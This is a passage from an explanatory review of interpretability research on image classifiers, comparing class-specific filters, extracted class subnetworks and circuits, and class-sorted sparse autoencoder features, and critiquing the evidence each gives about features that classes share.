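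The average feature contained 2.6 concepts on CUB-2011 and 4.9 on ImageNet. A CUB-2011 feature serves 20 classes on average, so each of its concepts serves about eight. On ImageNet, each concept serves about 20. Separating unrelated patterns therefore leaves plenty of sharing between classes.

These counts depend on the method. When the researchers clustered the pictures using DINOv3, a separate vision model, they found 4.3 concepts per bird feature instead of 2.6, but the network's lists of candidate classes improved by about the same amount with either method. The improvement is evidence that the splits aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show how many concepts a feature has. Splitting each feature's classes at random into groups of the same sizes would be a useful control, because any split stops a feature from adding to the scores of some wrong classes.

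### The case for class-specific designs

The class-detector objection is strongest when a class has only one feature. OPAL gives each class five, and in its pictures they focus on different parts, such as the ears of an Abyssinian cat, which is more informative than "it looks like an Abyssinian". With one feature per class, OPAL was also about one point less accurate than the ordinary network on average, but with three, five or ten it was more accurate.

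This only partly answers the objection. A late layer's activation at one position depends on a much larger area of the image than the patch the researchers display, so an "ear" slot could respond to the whole cat but most strongly at the ear. Researchers could test this by hiding the ear and checking whether only that slot's activation falls.

Defenders of single-class filters can also argue that shared features are not automatically easier to understand. MonoQPM was developed because QPM's features turned out to combine several concepts, and a pattern used for 100 ImageNet classes may have no name. A filter that serves one class at least has a clear label. Liang and colleagues' gate also lets similar classes share a filter where necessary.

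These designs have uses besides explanation. Someone who wants to know which filters to switch off for a class may not mind if they are class detectors. Liang and colleagues also found that the gated network helps detect adversarial examples. A simple classifier trained on its activations distinguished altered pictures from normal ones with slightly fewer errors, for instance 3.3% instead of 4.1% for one common attack.

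### What separation costs

| Design | Data | Ordinary network | Modified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, Liang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| Gate, Liang and colleagues | ImageNet | 69.8% | 67.8% |
| PICNN | CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| PICNN | Tiny ImageNet | 61.9% | 55.5% |
| OPAL, ConvNeXt-Tiny | CUB-2011 | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| QPM | CUB-2011 | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| QPM | ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.2% |

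Separating classes in a late layer has almost no effect on accuracy with ten classes but can lower it considerably with hundreds. OPAL, which adds channels for every class, avoided this loss on 200 classes of birds. Leavitt and Morcos found that raising selectivity lowered accuracy even with ten classes, but they raised selectivity throughout the network.

The accuracy losses on ImageNet may come from restricting the last layer rather than from losing shared features. QPM and the gate both restrict that layer, and both lost 1.9 points on ImageNet, even though QPM forces classes to share features.

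If a gated network recognises planes with six filters reserved for them, then six such filters can be enough. An ordinary network may not contain a similar group, because it trains without the gate that shaped these filters. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network still recognised planes without the filters that had responded to them most.

Ordinary networks also vary in how class-specific their features are. The software library PyTorch offers two versions of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and neither training procedure assigned filters to classes. According to figures in the QPM paper, a feature's top class accounts for 0.6% of its activation on average in the older version and 7.4% in the newer one. With a sparse final layer that used an average of 1.1 features per class, the newer version still classified 66% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Both versions have the same architecture and classes,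 so researchers have to measure class-specificity in the particular network they want to explain.

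## Cutting out the part of a network that serves one class

An ordinary network, trained without a gate, may still contain a part that provides most of its ability to recognize one class. To look for this part, researchers keep the trained weights fixed, identify the weights, units or connections the network needs to recognize that class, and switch off the rest. The part that remains is called a subnetwork, or circuit.

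Removing units one at a time can miss units that have backups. Subnetwork extraction selects many parts together. It also lets researchers compare classes directly, for example by counting the parts that the subnetworks for buses and cars share.

### Learning a mask over the weights

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) worked with individual weights. They argue that units can simply carry signals, because the weights do the computing and two tasks can use the same unit through different weights.

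Their mask has one entry per weight, either 1 (keep the weight) or 0 (set it to zero). Training changes the mask but never the weights. Each weight $i$ has an adjustable number $l_i$, and at every step the mask keeps the weight with probability $1/(1+e^{-l_i})$, which starts at 0.9. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the masked network's loss on the chosen pictures. The sum pushes every weight towards removal, so a weight tends to survive only if the loss would rise without it. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

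If $\alpha$ is too low, the mask keeps unnecessary weights, and classes seem to share more weights than they do. If it is too high, the mask removes weights that are necessary for the task. The researchers raised $\alpha$ until accuracy on the full task began to fall, then lowered it slightly.

To find weights that serve a single CIFAR-10 class, researchers trained one mask on all ten classes and then ten more, each with a different class left out of the training data. They kept the omitted class's connections in the output layer, because cutting them would have stopped the network from predicting that class regardless of what the earlier layers contained.

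Removing the weights exclusive to one class cut accuracy on that class by 40% to 60% in a small convolutional network and by almost 100% in a ResNet-110. Accuracy on the other nine classes hardly changed, except that removing the weights exclusive to cats improved accuracy on dogs, and vice versa. In many of the errors, the network chose a similar class. For example, it mistook planes for birds and ships, which often have the same blue background. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on class-exclusive weights.

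Part of the drop may occur because training favours masks that suppress the missing class, as well as masks that remove weights the other classes don't need. The network still has ten outputs, so on pictures of the other nine classes, lowering the missing class's probability reduces the loss. A useful control would leave the missing class's score out of the softmax while training the mask.

Weights that serve only one class can also compute the same feature as weights that serve another. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, a task that one adder could do for both pairs. The networks mostly learned to add twice, with different weights for each pair. The method was able to detect sharing, because when the researchers edited a network so that its hidden layers couldn't distinguish the two pairs, the masks showed almost complete sharing. An image classifier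 could likewise have one wheel detector for cars and a copy of it for buses. Copies are more likely in a network with spare weights, and the researchers found that networks with too little capacity tended to share more.

### Keeping only what one class needs

It is also possible to start from pictures of the one class. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks*, give each filter a number $\mu$ between 0 and 1 that scales its activation $r$. For each class, they adjust these numbers to minimise the classification loss plus, for every filter,

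$$\beta(\mu r)^2 + (r - \mu r)^2$$

The part with $\beta$ penalises any activation that gets through, and the other part penalises changes to the original activation. After 20 training steps, the filters with $\mu$ above 0.5 form the class's subnetwork.

This expression doesn't distinguish information about the chosen class, which the method aims to keep, from the rest, which it aims to penalise. For a fixed activation, the expression is smallest at $\mu = 1/(1+\beta)$, whatever the filter detects. Any preference for one filter over another must come from the classification loss, from effects on later layers, or from stopping after 20 steps. The classification loss favours filters that raise the class's score relative to other classes on pictures of that class. The method doesn't test whether those filters also serve other classes, because it uses no pictures of them.

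Most of the subnetworks recognised their own class better than the full network did. On ImageNet, accuracy for most classes rose from between 70% and 90% to above 90%. Accuracy above the full network's is a warning sign, because according to Hu and colleagues, a subnetwork can output its class regardless of the picture. A program that always answers "bus", for example, gets every bus right.

Hu and colleagues added a test that a subnetwork can't pass by giving the same answer for every image. They combined four pictures from random classes into one and checked whether the subnetwork's strongest activations fell on the picture of its own class. In VGG16, the activations did so more often in the later layers. This is better evidence that the filters respond to the class, but a filter that detects wheels would usually pass the test for cars, because four classes picked at random from 1,000 will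 seldom put a bus beside a car.

Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, encountered the same problem of constant answers and dealt with it during extraction. They pass one class's training pictures through the network and switch off every position in a layer's output that is never positive. These positions contribute nothing for that class because the network's activation function turns negative values into zero. At this stage the module labels every picture as its own class. They then restore some parts that respond to other classes, using pictures of those classes. The total number of these pictures is about the same as the number of target-class pictures, so with 200 classes and 1,000 target pictures, they use five from each other class. Finally, they merge the other classes' outputs into a single output for "not this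 class".

When the modules vote together, they classify almost as well as the original network, with accuracy falling by an average of 1.77 points over nine combinations of network and dataset. But the modules are large. The Jaccard index between a module and the full model (the number of parts in both divided by the number in either) averaged 0.63. Since a module is a piece of the model, this means it keeps roughly 63% of it. Two modules of that size must share at least 26% of the model, so the classes don't each have a separate part of the network.

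### Circuits in a vision transformer

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) extract connections between the components of a vision transformer, instead of weights or filters. The components are attention heads, which move information between patches of the image, and MLP blocks, which process each patch separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. In this study, a connection is one component's contribution to a later component's input.

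The Vi-CD method needs two versions of each picture, the original and a copy with the object painted out and the background intact. It goes through the connections one at a time, replacing each one's signal with the signal from the copy. If the class's score hardly changes, the method removes that connection from the circuit. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections kept almost all the accuracy on their class.

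Żukowska and colleagues compare two circuits $A$ and $B$ by the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, the circuits for two breeds of corgi, the Pembroke and the Cardigan, shared far more connections than the circuits for the Pembroke corgi and the revolver did. The revolver's circuit was most like those of the rifle and the assault rifle.

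Two runs on the same class, with different samples of 128 pictures, also gave different circuits. Their overlap was between 0.6 and 0.8, which for circuits of equal size means that 75 to 89 of every 100 connections were shared. About a third of the connections (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of a class's runs. An overlap between two classes needs to be compared with these figures, because an overlap of 0.6 between two breeds would be as high as between some pairs of runs on one breed.

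Hu and colleagues had also found more overlap between similar classes, but the difference was small. For each ImageNet class, they compared its subnetwork with those of the classes that the network mistakes it for, and with those of all the others:

| Network | Overlap with classes it gets mistaken for | Overlap with other classes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 78.6% | 73.7% |
| ResNet50 | 59.4% | 57.1% |
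| DenseNet121 | 53.4% | 51.4% |
| DARTS-Net | 60.0% | 53.0% |

Most of this overlap exists between any two classes. In VGG16 it was above roughly 90% in the first seven layers, which detect features such as edges and colours that almost every class needs. A single figure for the whole network combines these layers with the later ones, so overlap is much easier to interpret layer by layer.

### How related classes can share circuits and still have exclusive weights

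Csordás and colleagues found that a class depends on weights that no other class needs, and Żukowska and colleagues found that related classes share much of their circuits. Both can be true, because Żukowska and colleagues measured how much the circuits overlap, while Csordás and colleagues used masks to measure the damage from removing the parts that aren't shared.

Take the bus example again, and add a constant of −1 to the bus score so that a wheel without a row of windows counts as a car:

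- car = 2 × wheel − 1 × row
- bus = 2 × wheel + 2 × row − 1
- bird = 2 × feather

Suppose the wheel detector has 80 weights and the row detector has 20. The bus class uses all 100 and the car class uses only the wheel detector's 80, so the overlap is 0.8. A mask trained on cars and birds keeps those 80 weights but drops the row detector's 20, because the row detector never responds to either class. A bus picture then scores 2 for car and 1 for bus. Accuracy on buses falls from 100% to zero, even though four fifths of the bus's subnetwork remains. The network labels buses as cars rather than birds because the wheel detector is intact. The pattern of errors that Csordás and colleagues report is itself evidence that classes share features.

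Researchers will also tend to find more sharing between classes when they divide the network into larger parts, because two classes can use the same part for different signals. A connection in Vi-CD, which carries hundreds of numbers from one component to another, is a much larger part than a single weight.

The two methods also treat backgrounds differently. Vi-CD leaves the background in both versions of a picture, so a connection that carries only background information makes no difference to the comparison and is left out of the circuit. The masks of Csordás and colleagues can include such connections. In their experiment, the features that planes share with ships may come mostly from blue backgrounds, and a Vi-CD circuit would leave out most of those features.

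Żukowska and colleagues also merged pairs of class circuits and found that the merged circuits could tell the two classes apart. They suggest that the model organises its computation into separable mechanisms instead of entangled ones. But when they extracted circuits specifically for distinguishing two classes, most of the connections also appeared in both classes' own circuits, which is evidence against separability. This overlap is probably exaggerated, because they pooled each class's circuits over repeated runs before counting. A connection with only a 10% chance of appearing in a run has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs, and a 77% chance of doing so for both classes.

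### Repeated runs, untrained networks and random splits

Repeating the extraction for the same class shows how much the resulting subnetworks differ. Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for each of 100 combinations of a network and a pair of CIFAR-10 classes, and the two masks overlapped by 93% on average. This doesn't show that masks are more reliable than Vi-CD, because Vi-CD's runs also used different samples of pictures. Żukowska and colleagues found that larger samples made their circuits more consistent.

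The overlap between neurons selected for different classes can be consistent and still have little to do with what the network has learned. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) tested this with a vision transformer and the 20 broad groups of classes in CIFAR-100, such as fish and people. For each group, they used the neurons' activations to select about 12.5% of the neurons in the MLP blocks, both in the trained network and in an untrained one with random weights. The groups whose neurons overlapped most in the trained network also tended to overlap most in the untrained one, although the amount of overlap differed.

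An untrained network hasn't learned to detect wheels or fins, so the part of the pattern that it reproduces must come from the pictures themselves, perhaps from similar colours, or from the way the researchers select neurons. The two groups of vehicles overlapped little in the untrained network and much more in the trained one. That increase is better evidence of a learned shared feature than the overlap alone. Pochinkov and colleagues used only one untrained network and left out the attention heads, so the comparison would be worth repeating.

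They also switched off the selected neurons in the trained network and found that removing one group's neurons could harm a second group more than removing the second group's neurons harmed the first. The Jaccard index can't measure this asymmetry because it has the same value in both directions.

An untrained network is harder to use as a control for circuits like those of Vi-CD, because it can't recognise a corgi and so has no accuracy to preserve. Researchers could instead select the connections that most affect the untrained network's "corgi" score, do the same for "revolver", and measure how much the two sets overlap.

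In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) studied an AlexNet filter that responds to both terrier faces and metal cylinders. They extracted one circuit to preserve the filter's response to terriers and another to preserve its response to cylinders. The circuits used much the same parts of the first layer but differed in later layers. When made small enough, each preserved the response to its own pictures but not to the others. Extracting two circuits from a random split of the pictures tests whether this separation comes from the categories.

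Then they mixed the pictures, split them into two random halves, and extracted a circuit for each half. These circuits overlapped heavily in every layer, and neither worked better for its own half than for the other. So the earlier separation came from the difference between terriers and cylinders, not just from using two different sets of pictures. The experiment concerns one filter's response, not a class score, but the same control would work for classes. If the corgi and revolver circuits differed no more than circuits for two random halves of a mixture of corgi and revolver pictures, we could not attribute their difference to the classes.

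Żukowska and colleagues used random connections as a control in an experiment on weapons. They measured how often OpenCLIP wrongly matched harmless pictures with captions into which a benchmark's makers had inserted danger-related words. Weakening the danger-related signals along a weapon circuit cut the rate from 11.7% to about 5%. Doing the same along an equal number of random connections cut it to about 9%, so roughly two fifths of the effect didn't depend on having found the right circuit. The circuits for revolver, rifle and assault rifle worked about equally well (5.7%, 4.9% and 5.2%), which suggests that the useful part was something the three weapons share.

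### A subnetwork can suffice without being the one in use

Even if a subnetwork is sufficient for a class, the full network may recognise the class differently. Suppose the full network has two wheel detectors, and the next layer adds their outputs. If one detector is enough, a method that favours small subnetworks will keep only one, and the choice may be random. Two runs could then produce working subnetworks that share no wheel-detector weights, while the full network uses both detectors on every picture.

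Żukowska and colleagues think this kind of redundancy explains why their runs differ, and they suggest thinking of a class as having a distribution of plausible circuits. That may be right, but they also note that small differences early in pruning can grow as it continues. We can't use overlap alone to distinguish real alternatives from this kind of noise. One test would be to remove the connections found only in one run's circuit from the full network, and see whether those found only in the other run's circuit take over.

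The addition experiments by Csordás and colleagues show that weights sufficient for a task may not be necessary for it. The mask for one pair of numbers picked out weights that could add that pair perfectly. When the researchers removed those weights from the hidden layers and left the input and output layers complete, accuracy on the same pair was still about 90%, because the network had other ways to do the sum. When they also cut the input and output layers down to the weights in the mask for the full task, accuracy in their feedforward network was 7%. Whether the removed weights looked necessary depended on how much of the rest of the network remained.

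Masking can create a computation that the full network doesn't perform. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work got useful performance from networks with random weights by training only masks, so choosing which weights to keep is itself a way of training. They checked for this by masking only the early layers or only the late ones. If masking had changed what the layers compute, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones. In nearly every case, including the small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell only a little, which is good evidence that those masks mostly preserved the original computation. The class subnetworks of Hu and colleagues need the same test more urgently, because a subnetwork that labels every picture as its own class is not doing what the full network does.

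## Sparse features sorted by class

Masks and circuits keep or remove parts that a network already has. If a single unit responds to both wheels and dog faces, no selection of units can keep the response to wheels while removing the response to faces. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features that researchers can sort by class and select instead of units.

### Learning a dictionary

The classifier's own weights stay fixed. Researchers run many pictures through it, save one layer's activations, and train a small second network to reproduce them. For an activation vector $x$, this network computes

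$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list $z$ holds the feature activations and is usually several times longer than $x$. The ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up these directions in proportion to the features' activations. Training minimises

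$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second keeps most features at zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest activations. Researchers usually judge the result by explained variance, the share of the variation in $x$ that the reconstruction captures.

Neither term uses class labels, but the sparsity penalty can determine whether the dictionary includes a shared feature. Suppose a layer has a wheel unit and a row-of-windows unit, and a car is (1, 0) and a bus is (1, 1). One dictionary has a wheel feature and a row feature. Another has a "car" feature in the direction (1, 0) and a "bus" feature in the direction (1, 1). Both reconstruct the two pictures perfectly. If every direction has length 1, the feature activations for a bus add up to 2 in the first dictionary and 1.41 in the second, while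 those for a car add up to 1 in both. The penalty is therefore lower for the second dictionary, in which the two classes share no features.

Removing the "bus" feature would then erase the activations for a bus picture without changing those for car pictures. The feature would appear specific to buses, even though the network uses one unit to detect wheels on both vehicles. A separate wheel feature becomes the better choice when wheels occur in more combinations than the dictionary can hold.

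### Matching features to classes

The next step after building the dictionary is to find which features go with which class. *SALVE* averages each feature's activation over a class's pictures and picks the features with the largest averages. Another method counts how many of a class's pictures activate the feature. Like the class selectivity index, both methods measure how features respond to a class's pictures, not whether the classifier uses those features.

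Counting how often a feature is active in each class can at least show whether classes share it. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, trained autoencoders on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. In one trained on bird photographs, a feature was active in 29 of 30 pictures of Western gulls, 27 of 30 of California gulls and 23 of 30 of mallards, but almost never in pictures of warblers or hummingbirds. Anyone who looked only at its top class would call it a Western gull feature. The pictures that activated it most strongly showed birds with grey upper parts and white underparts.

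Some features cover a whole family of classes. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree, so several species come under "whale". In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found the smallest WordNet group containing all the classes that a feature responds to, then calculated the share of the group's classes that it covers. In a late layer of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, 90 features that responded to more than one class covered their group completely. There were features for whales, for sharks and rays, and for warships.

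Such features are rare. Across all the layers, 479 of 491,520 sparse features had a coverage above 0.99. That is still far more than the 6 that Olson and colleagues found among the same number of random directions, and none of the 61,440 original units had coverage that high. The measure also misses a lot of sharing. For example, a stripe feature that responded to zebras and tigers would have low coverage, because the smallest group that contains both also contains every dog.

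### Class directions that overlap

Chatzoudis and colleagues also compared whole classes. For each class in CIFAR-100, they took the ten pictures that CLIP classified most confidently and averaged their sparse features to get one direction per class. Adding this direction to a picture's activations should push CLIP's answer towards the class. The mean cosine similarity between the directions of two classes was 0.23, so most pairs overlapped only moderately. But the similarity between beetle and cockroach was 0.91, so adding the beetle direction should also push CLIP strongly towards cockroach. Mouse and shrew reached 0.89, and bowl and cup 0.80.

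I would expect, though, that much of this has little to do with sparse features.

 

Chatzoudis and colleagues prove that decoding a picture's active features gives back its original activations minus a fixed centre, apart from reconstruction error. The class directions are therefore close to ordinary class averages, and comparing those averages without an autoencoder would be a useful control. The mean cosine of 0.23 also depends on the centre. If 100 directions had equal length and were measured from their exact average, their mean cosine would be −0.01. Part of the 0.23 may therefore come from something most classes have in common, rather than from features shared by particular pairs.

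### Suppressing a feature

The classifier in *SALVE* is a ResNet-18 with ten ImageNet classes, and one feature dominated each class. Suppressing the dominant "church" feature cut accuracy on churches to nearly zero but hardly affected the other nine classes. On CIFAR-100, more classes shared the dominant features, and suppressing a feature affected other classes more.

Two other editing methods, one of which didn't use sparse features, also disabled a class with few side effects. Success at this task is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

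The edit also reaches beyond the chosen feature. It multiplies every class's weight on unit $j$ by

$$\max(0,\; 1 - \alpha\,|c_j|)$$

where $c_j$ is the chosen feature's contribution to that unit and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. The factor is the same for all classes, so the edit weakens any other feature that uses the same units.

This complicates the case of the "tower" feature, whose suppression reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but not on churches. Churches have other features the classifier can use, such as steeples and stained glass, and *SALVE* suggests that some old, column-shaped pumps depend on the tower feature. But accuracy on pumps may also have fallen because another pump feature uses the same units. Suppressing the tower feature slightly improved accuracy on chain saws, which *SALVE* takes to mean that towers count as evidence against chain saws, though weaker competition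 from the other classes could have the same effect.

### Landing gear and flap fairings

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, switched off features directly. The ConvNeXt classifier recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Its last stage divides a picture into a 7 × 7 grid, and Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the activations at each position.

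Sharma chose eight features that looked meaningful and examined the 50 patches that activated each one most strongly. For one landing-gear feature, all 50 patches showed a Boeing 737. A second feature responded only to the Dash 8 and a third only to the Boeing 747. A feature for flap track fairings, the pods under a wing that cover the flap mechanism, was much less selective. The Airbus A330, its most common aircraft family, appeared in 36% of its patches.

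A feature's top 50 patches are a small sample and may come from only a handful of photographs, since the test set averages about 14 pictures per family and each picture supplies 49 patches. The top 50 also don't show any weaker responses the feature may have to other aircraft.

Sharma then compared two kinds of ablation, averaged over the eight features:

| Change | Drop in the true class's score | Predictions changed |
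|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's patch and its neighbours | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Switch off the feature everywhere | 0.10 | 0% |
| Switch off a random feature everywhere | 0.00 | 0% |

Blurring a region removes everything the network could detect there, while switching off one feature removes only a small part of it. Sharma concludes that the evidence for a class is spread over many features and positions. The comparison with random patches probably exaggerates the importance of the chosen regions, because a random patch may show mostly sky. Random patches on the aircraft would be a fairer control.

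The individual results show that a more selective feature isn't necessarily more important. Blurring around the flap fairings, the least selective of the eight features, changed 54% of predictions, while blurring around the landing gear that appeared only on the Boeing 737 changed 4%, one of the smallest effects. Eight hand-picked features can't establish a general rule.

### Splitting a unit without reconstruction error

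Passing activations through an autoencoder already changes a network's output, so Sharma measured the effect of switching off a feature by comparing the result with the output for the unedited reconstruction. The change from reconstruction alone can be large. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced CLIP's final activations with reconstructions, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell from 56.6% to 36.3%. A dictionary with such errors omits information that the model uses to distinguish classes, and sorting the dictionary's features can't recover that information.

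Hesse and colleagues avoid the error by splitting a channel exactly. Take the channel that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. They divide its incoming weights into those that mainly serve the clock pattern ($A$), those that mainly serve the cauliflower pattern ($B$) and the rest ($S$). One new channel gets $A + S$ and the other gets $B + S$. A third channel gets $S$, which the network subtracts:

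$$(A + S) + (B + S) - S = A + B + S$$

The two new channels sum to the original channel, so the network's predictions stay the same. Across all the split channels, the first new channel had 114% of the original activation on its own class and −21% on the other class. The second had 125% on its own class and −9% on the other.

This method needs class labels and handles two classes at a time. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. It collects the inputs that most strongly activate a unit and groups them by which units in the preceding layer drive the response. It then splits the unit into one part per group. Each incoming weight goes to the parts that clearly depend on it, or to all parts equally if none clearly does. In DINOv2, accuracy stayed at 84.3% after the split, while most of the sparse autoencoders tested lowered it, in one case to 77.6%.

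A random division of the weights would also add up exactly to the original unit, so exactness alone doesn't show that the parts mean anything. As evidence that they do, Bağcı and colleagues measure how similar the pictures that most strongly activate each part are to each other. They report a score of 65 out of 100 for the parts, compared with 36 for the original units and 57 for the best autoencoder.

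Splitting units, like MonoQPM, separates unrelated patterns but keeps features that classes genuinely share. DUNE splits each unit separately, so several units may each end up with a wheel part. Removing one of these parts may therefore not remove all of the network's evidence of wheels.

### Sorting features during training

Labels can also be used to train the dictionary itself. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained a version of their autoencoder with an extra loss term that pulls each picture's features towards the average for its class. Increasing the term's weight from 0.1 to 2 raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 68.8% to 70.8%, but the share of variance that the reconstruction missed rose from 34% to 57%.

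*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur et al., 2026) trains the dictionary together with a table, $M$, that assigns features to classes. It uses CLIP's activations for ImageNet pictures, and its dictionary has 16,384 features, about 380 of which are active for each picture. The table has one row per feature and one column per class. An entry close to 1 means that the feature is assigned to the class, and an entry close to 0 means that it isn't.

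The researchers fix the total number of claims at 655,360, an average of 40 per feature, because without a limit every feature could claim every class. Training determines how this total is divided. Each feature $i$ receives a budget $k_i$, and a smooth version of "choose the $k_i$ highest" turns a row of learned scores into claims that add up to $k_i$. Some features become specialists with a budget of about 1, and others become generalists that claim many classes.

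The 16,384 features have 655,360 links to the 1,000 classes, an average of about 655 per class. An exclusive feature is linked to only one class, so exclusive features can account for at most 16,384 of these links, or 2.5%. Each class can therefore have at most about 16 exclusive features on average, and the other 639 or so must be shared.

### The agreement loss

An agreement loss connects the table to the dictionary. For each picture, the researchers compute the fraction of active features that claim class $c$:

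$$s_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i\, M_{i,c}$$

Here $n$ is the number of active features, and $p_i$ is close to 1 for an active feature and close to 0 for an inactive one. Suppose a picture of a bus activates four features: a wheel assigned to car and bus, a row of windows assigned to bus, a road assigned to car and bus, and a sky assigned to bird. The fraction of active features assigned to each class is 0.75 for bus, 0.5 for car and 0.25 for bird.

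The loss treats these fractions as class scores. For a picture of class $y$, it is

$$L_{\text{agree}} = -s_y + \log \sum_c e^{s_c}$$

and the researchers add 0.2 times this amount to the reconstruction error. Training can reduce the loss by changing the table, so that the active features claim the right class. It can also change the encoder, so that the picture activates features that already claim its class. This second route distinguishes the method from labelling a finished dictionary.

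The loss does little to stop two similar classes from sharing a feature. The fractions lie between 0 and 1, so with 1,000 classes the softmax never gives a class a probability above 0.3%. For a bus picture, raising the bus fraction by 0.1 reduces the loss by almost 0.1, while lowering the car fraction by the same amount reduces it by less than 0.0003. A feature has to raise the fractions of a great many wrong classes before the loss increases noticeably, so a wheel feature shared by cars and buses is nearly as good as an exclusive one.

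Stępień and colleagues also work out the best table for a fixed dictionary, using a simpler loss without the logarithm. If every picture has the same number of active features, the best table assigns a feature to each class in which it is active in more than a certain share of the pictures. These assignments therefore also record which classes a feature responds to, not whether the classifier uses it.

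### What the labels add and cost

The researchers compared three variants of their method with ordinary autoencoders and with a control trained on shuffled labels. They recommend the "Hard" variant, which learns which features to activate from a simpler training signal than the main "soft-gradient" variant uses.

The researchers classify a picture without training a separate classifier by choosing the class with the highest fraction $s_c$. The Hard variant was right 78.9% of the time and the shuffled control 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing. But an ordinary autoencoder with a sparsity penalty reached 76.0% when the researchers matched its features to classes after training. Most of the class structure was therefore available without using labels to train the dictionary.

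Using the labels made the reconstruction worse. An ordinary autoencoder that selects active features in the same way explained 97.3% of the variance, compared with 93.4% for the soft-gradient variant and 91.0% for the Hard variant. The shuffled control explained 97.7%, so the drop comes from the class information, not the added components.

### Targeted probe perturbation

A dictionary sorted by class should let researchers remove one class without affecting the others. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests this with linear probes. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) introduced it for language models, and *SAEBench* (2025) includes it in a set of standard tests.

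The test trains one probe per class to distinguish the class from a random mixture of the others. It then removes the features most relevant to class $i$ and measures every probe again. If $A_j$ is the original accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after the removal of class $i$'s features, the score is

$$\text{TPP} = \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

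*AdaptiveK* (2025) gives the same formula with changes in accuracy instead of drops, which reverses the sign. A high score means the removal lowers the accuracy of the class's own probe much more than it lowers the average accuracy of the other probes. Stępień and colleagues tested 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with equal numbers of pictures from inside and outside each class. A probe that has lost all its information is then right half the time, so a score of about 0.5 is close to the maximum.

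| Autoencoder | 20 features removed | 200 removed | 600 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same selection rule | 0.450 | 0.266 | 0.051 |
| Ordinary, sparsity penalty | 0.428 | 0.465 | 0.432 |
| Shuffled labels | **0.453** | 0.272 | 0.052 |
| ClasSAE, soft-gradient | 0.082 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| ClasSAE, Hard | 0.064 | **0.479** | **0.517** |

The control trained on meaningless labels scores best when 20 features are removed. When 600 are removed, the Hard variant scores best, at 0.517, compared with 0.432 for the best ordinary autoencoder.

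Stępień and colleagues explain the first result by the number of features each dictionary uses for a class. An ordinary dictionary concentrates the information in a few features, so removing 20 is enough. Their dictionary spreads it over many more, and 20 is a small fraction of the roughly 655 assigned to a class. This explanation is convincing because the control, trained on shuffled labels, scores almost the same as the ordinary autoencoder with the same selection rule at all three settings. The control evidently learned something close to an ordinary dictionary.

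Which method scores higher therefore depends on how many features the test removes. Comparing each method at its best setting is fairer, and gives 0.517 for the Hard variant and 0.465 for the best ordinary autoencoder. Class-guided training still scores higher, but by about 0.05 instead of 0.085.

The control shuffled the labels only for training the dictionary, and the test still used the true labels to choose which features to remove. The score of 0.453 therefore shows only that a dictionary can separate classes without having learned from their labels. Researchers could check the test itself by removing random sets of active features of the same size.

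Another version of the test edits each feature according to how strongly it is associated with the class, so nobody has to choose a number of features. For the ClasSAE models, the associations come from the learned table. The control now scored 0.001, since its table is meaningless, while the Hard variant scored 0.469 and the best ordinary autoencoder 0.453. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) objects that TPP favours whichever method changes the activations more. This version helps answer that objection, because the Hard variant's edits were, by the researchers' measure, only about a quarter as strong as those of the best ordinary autoencoder.

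### Why a good score doesn't mean exclusive features

TPP averages the damage over all the other classes, so it can hide damage to a closely related class. Suppose removing the beetle features ruins the beetle and cockroach probes equally and leaves the other 48 intact. This removal contributes 0.49 to the score, compared with 0.50 if the cockroach probe had been unaffected. With 50 classes drawn from 1,000, a given class's closest relative has only about a 5% chance of being in the test.

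The probes also favour shared features. Few pictures in a random mixture show insects, so a probe can recognise beetles well enough by detecting insects in general. Removing general insect features then counts as successfully removing "beetle".

When the test removes 600 features for a class, on average no more than 16 of them can be exclusive to that class. If the probes for other classes still work after the removal, that is mostly because they have other features to rely on, or because the classes that share the removed features aren't among the 50 classes.

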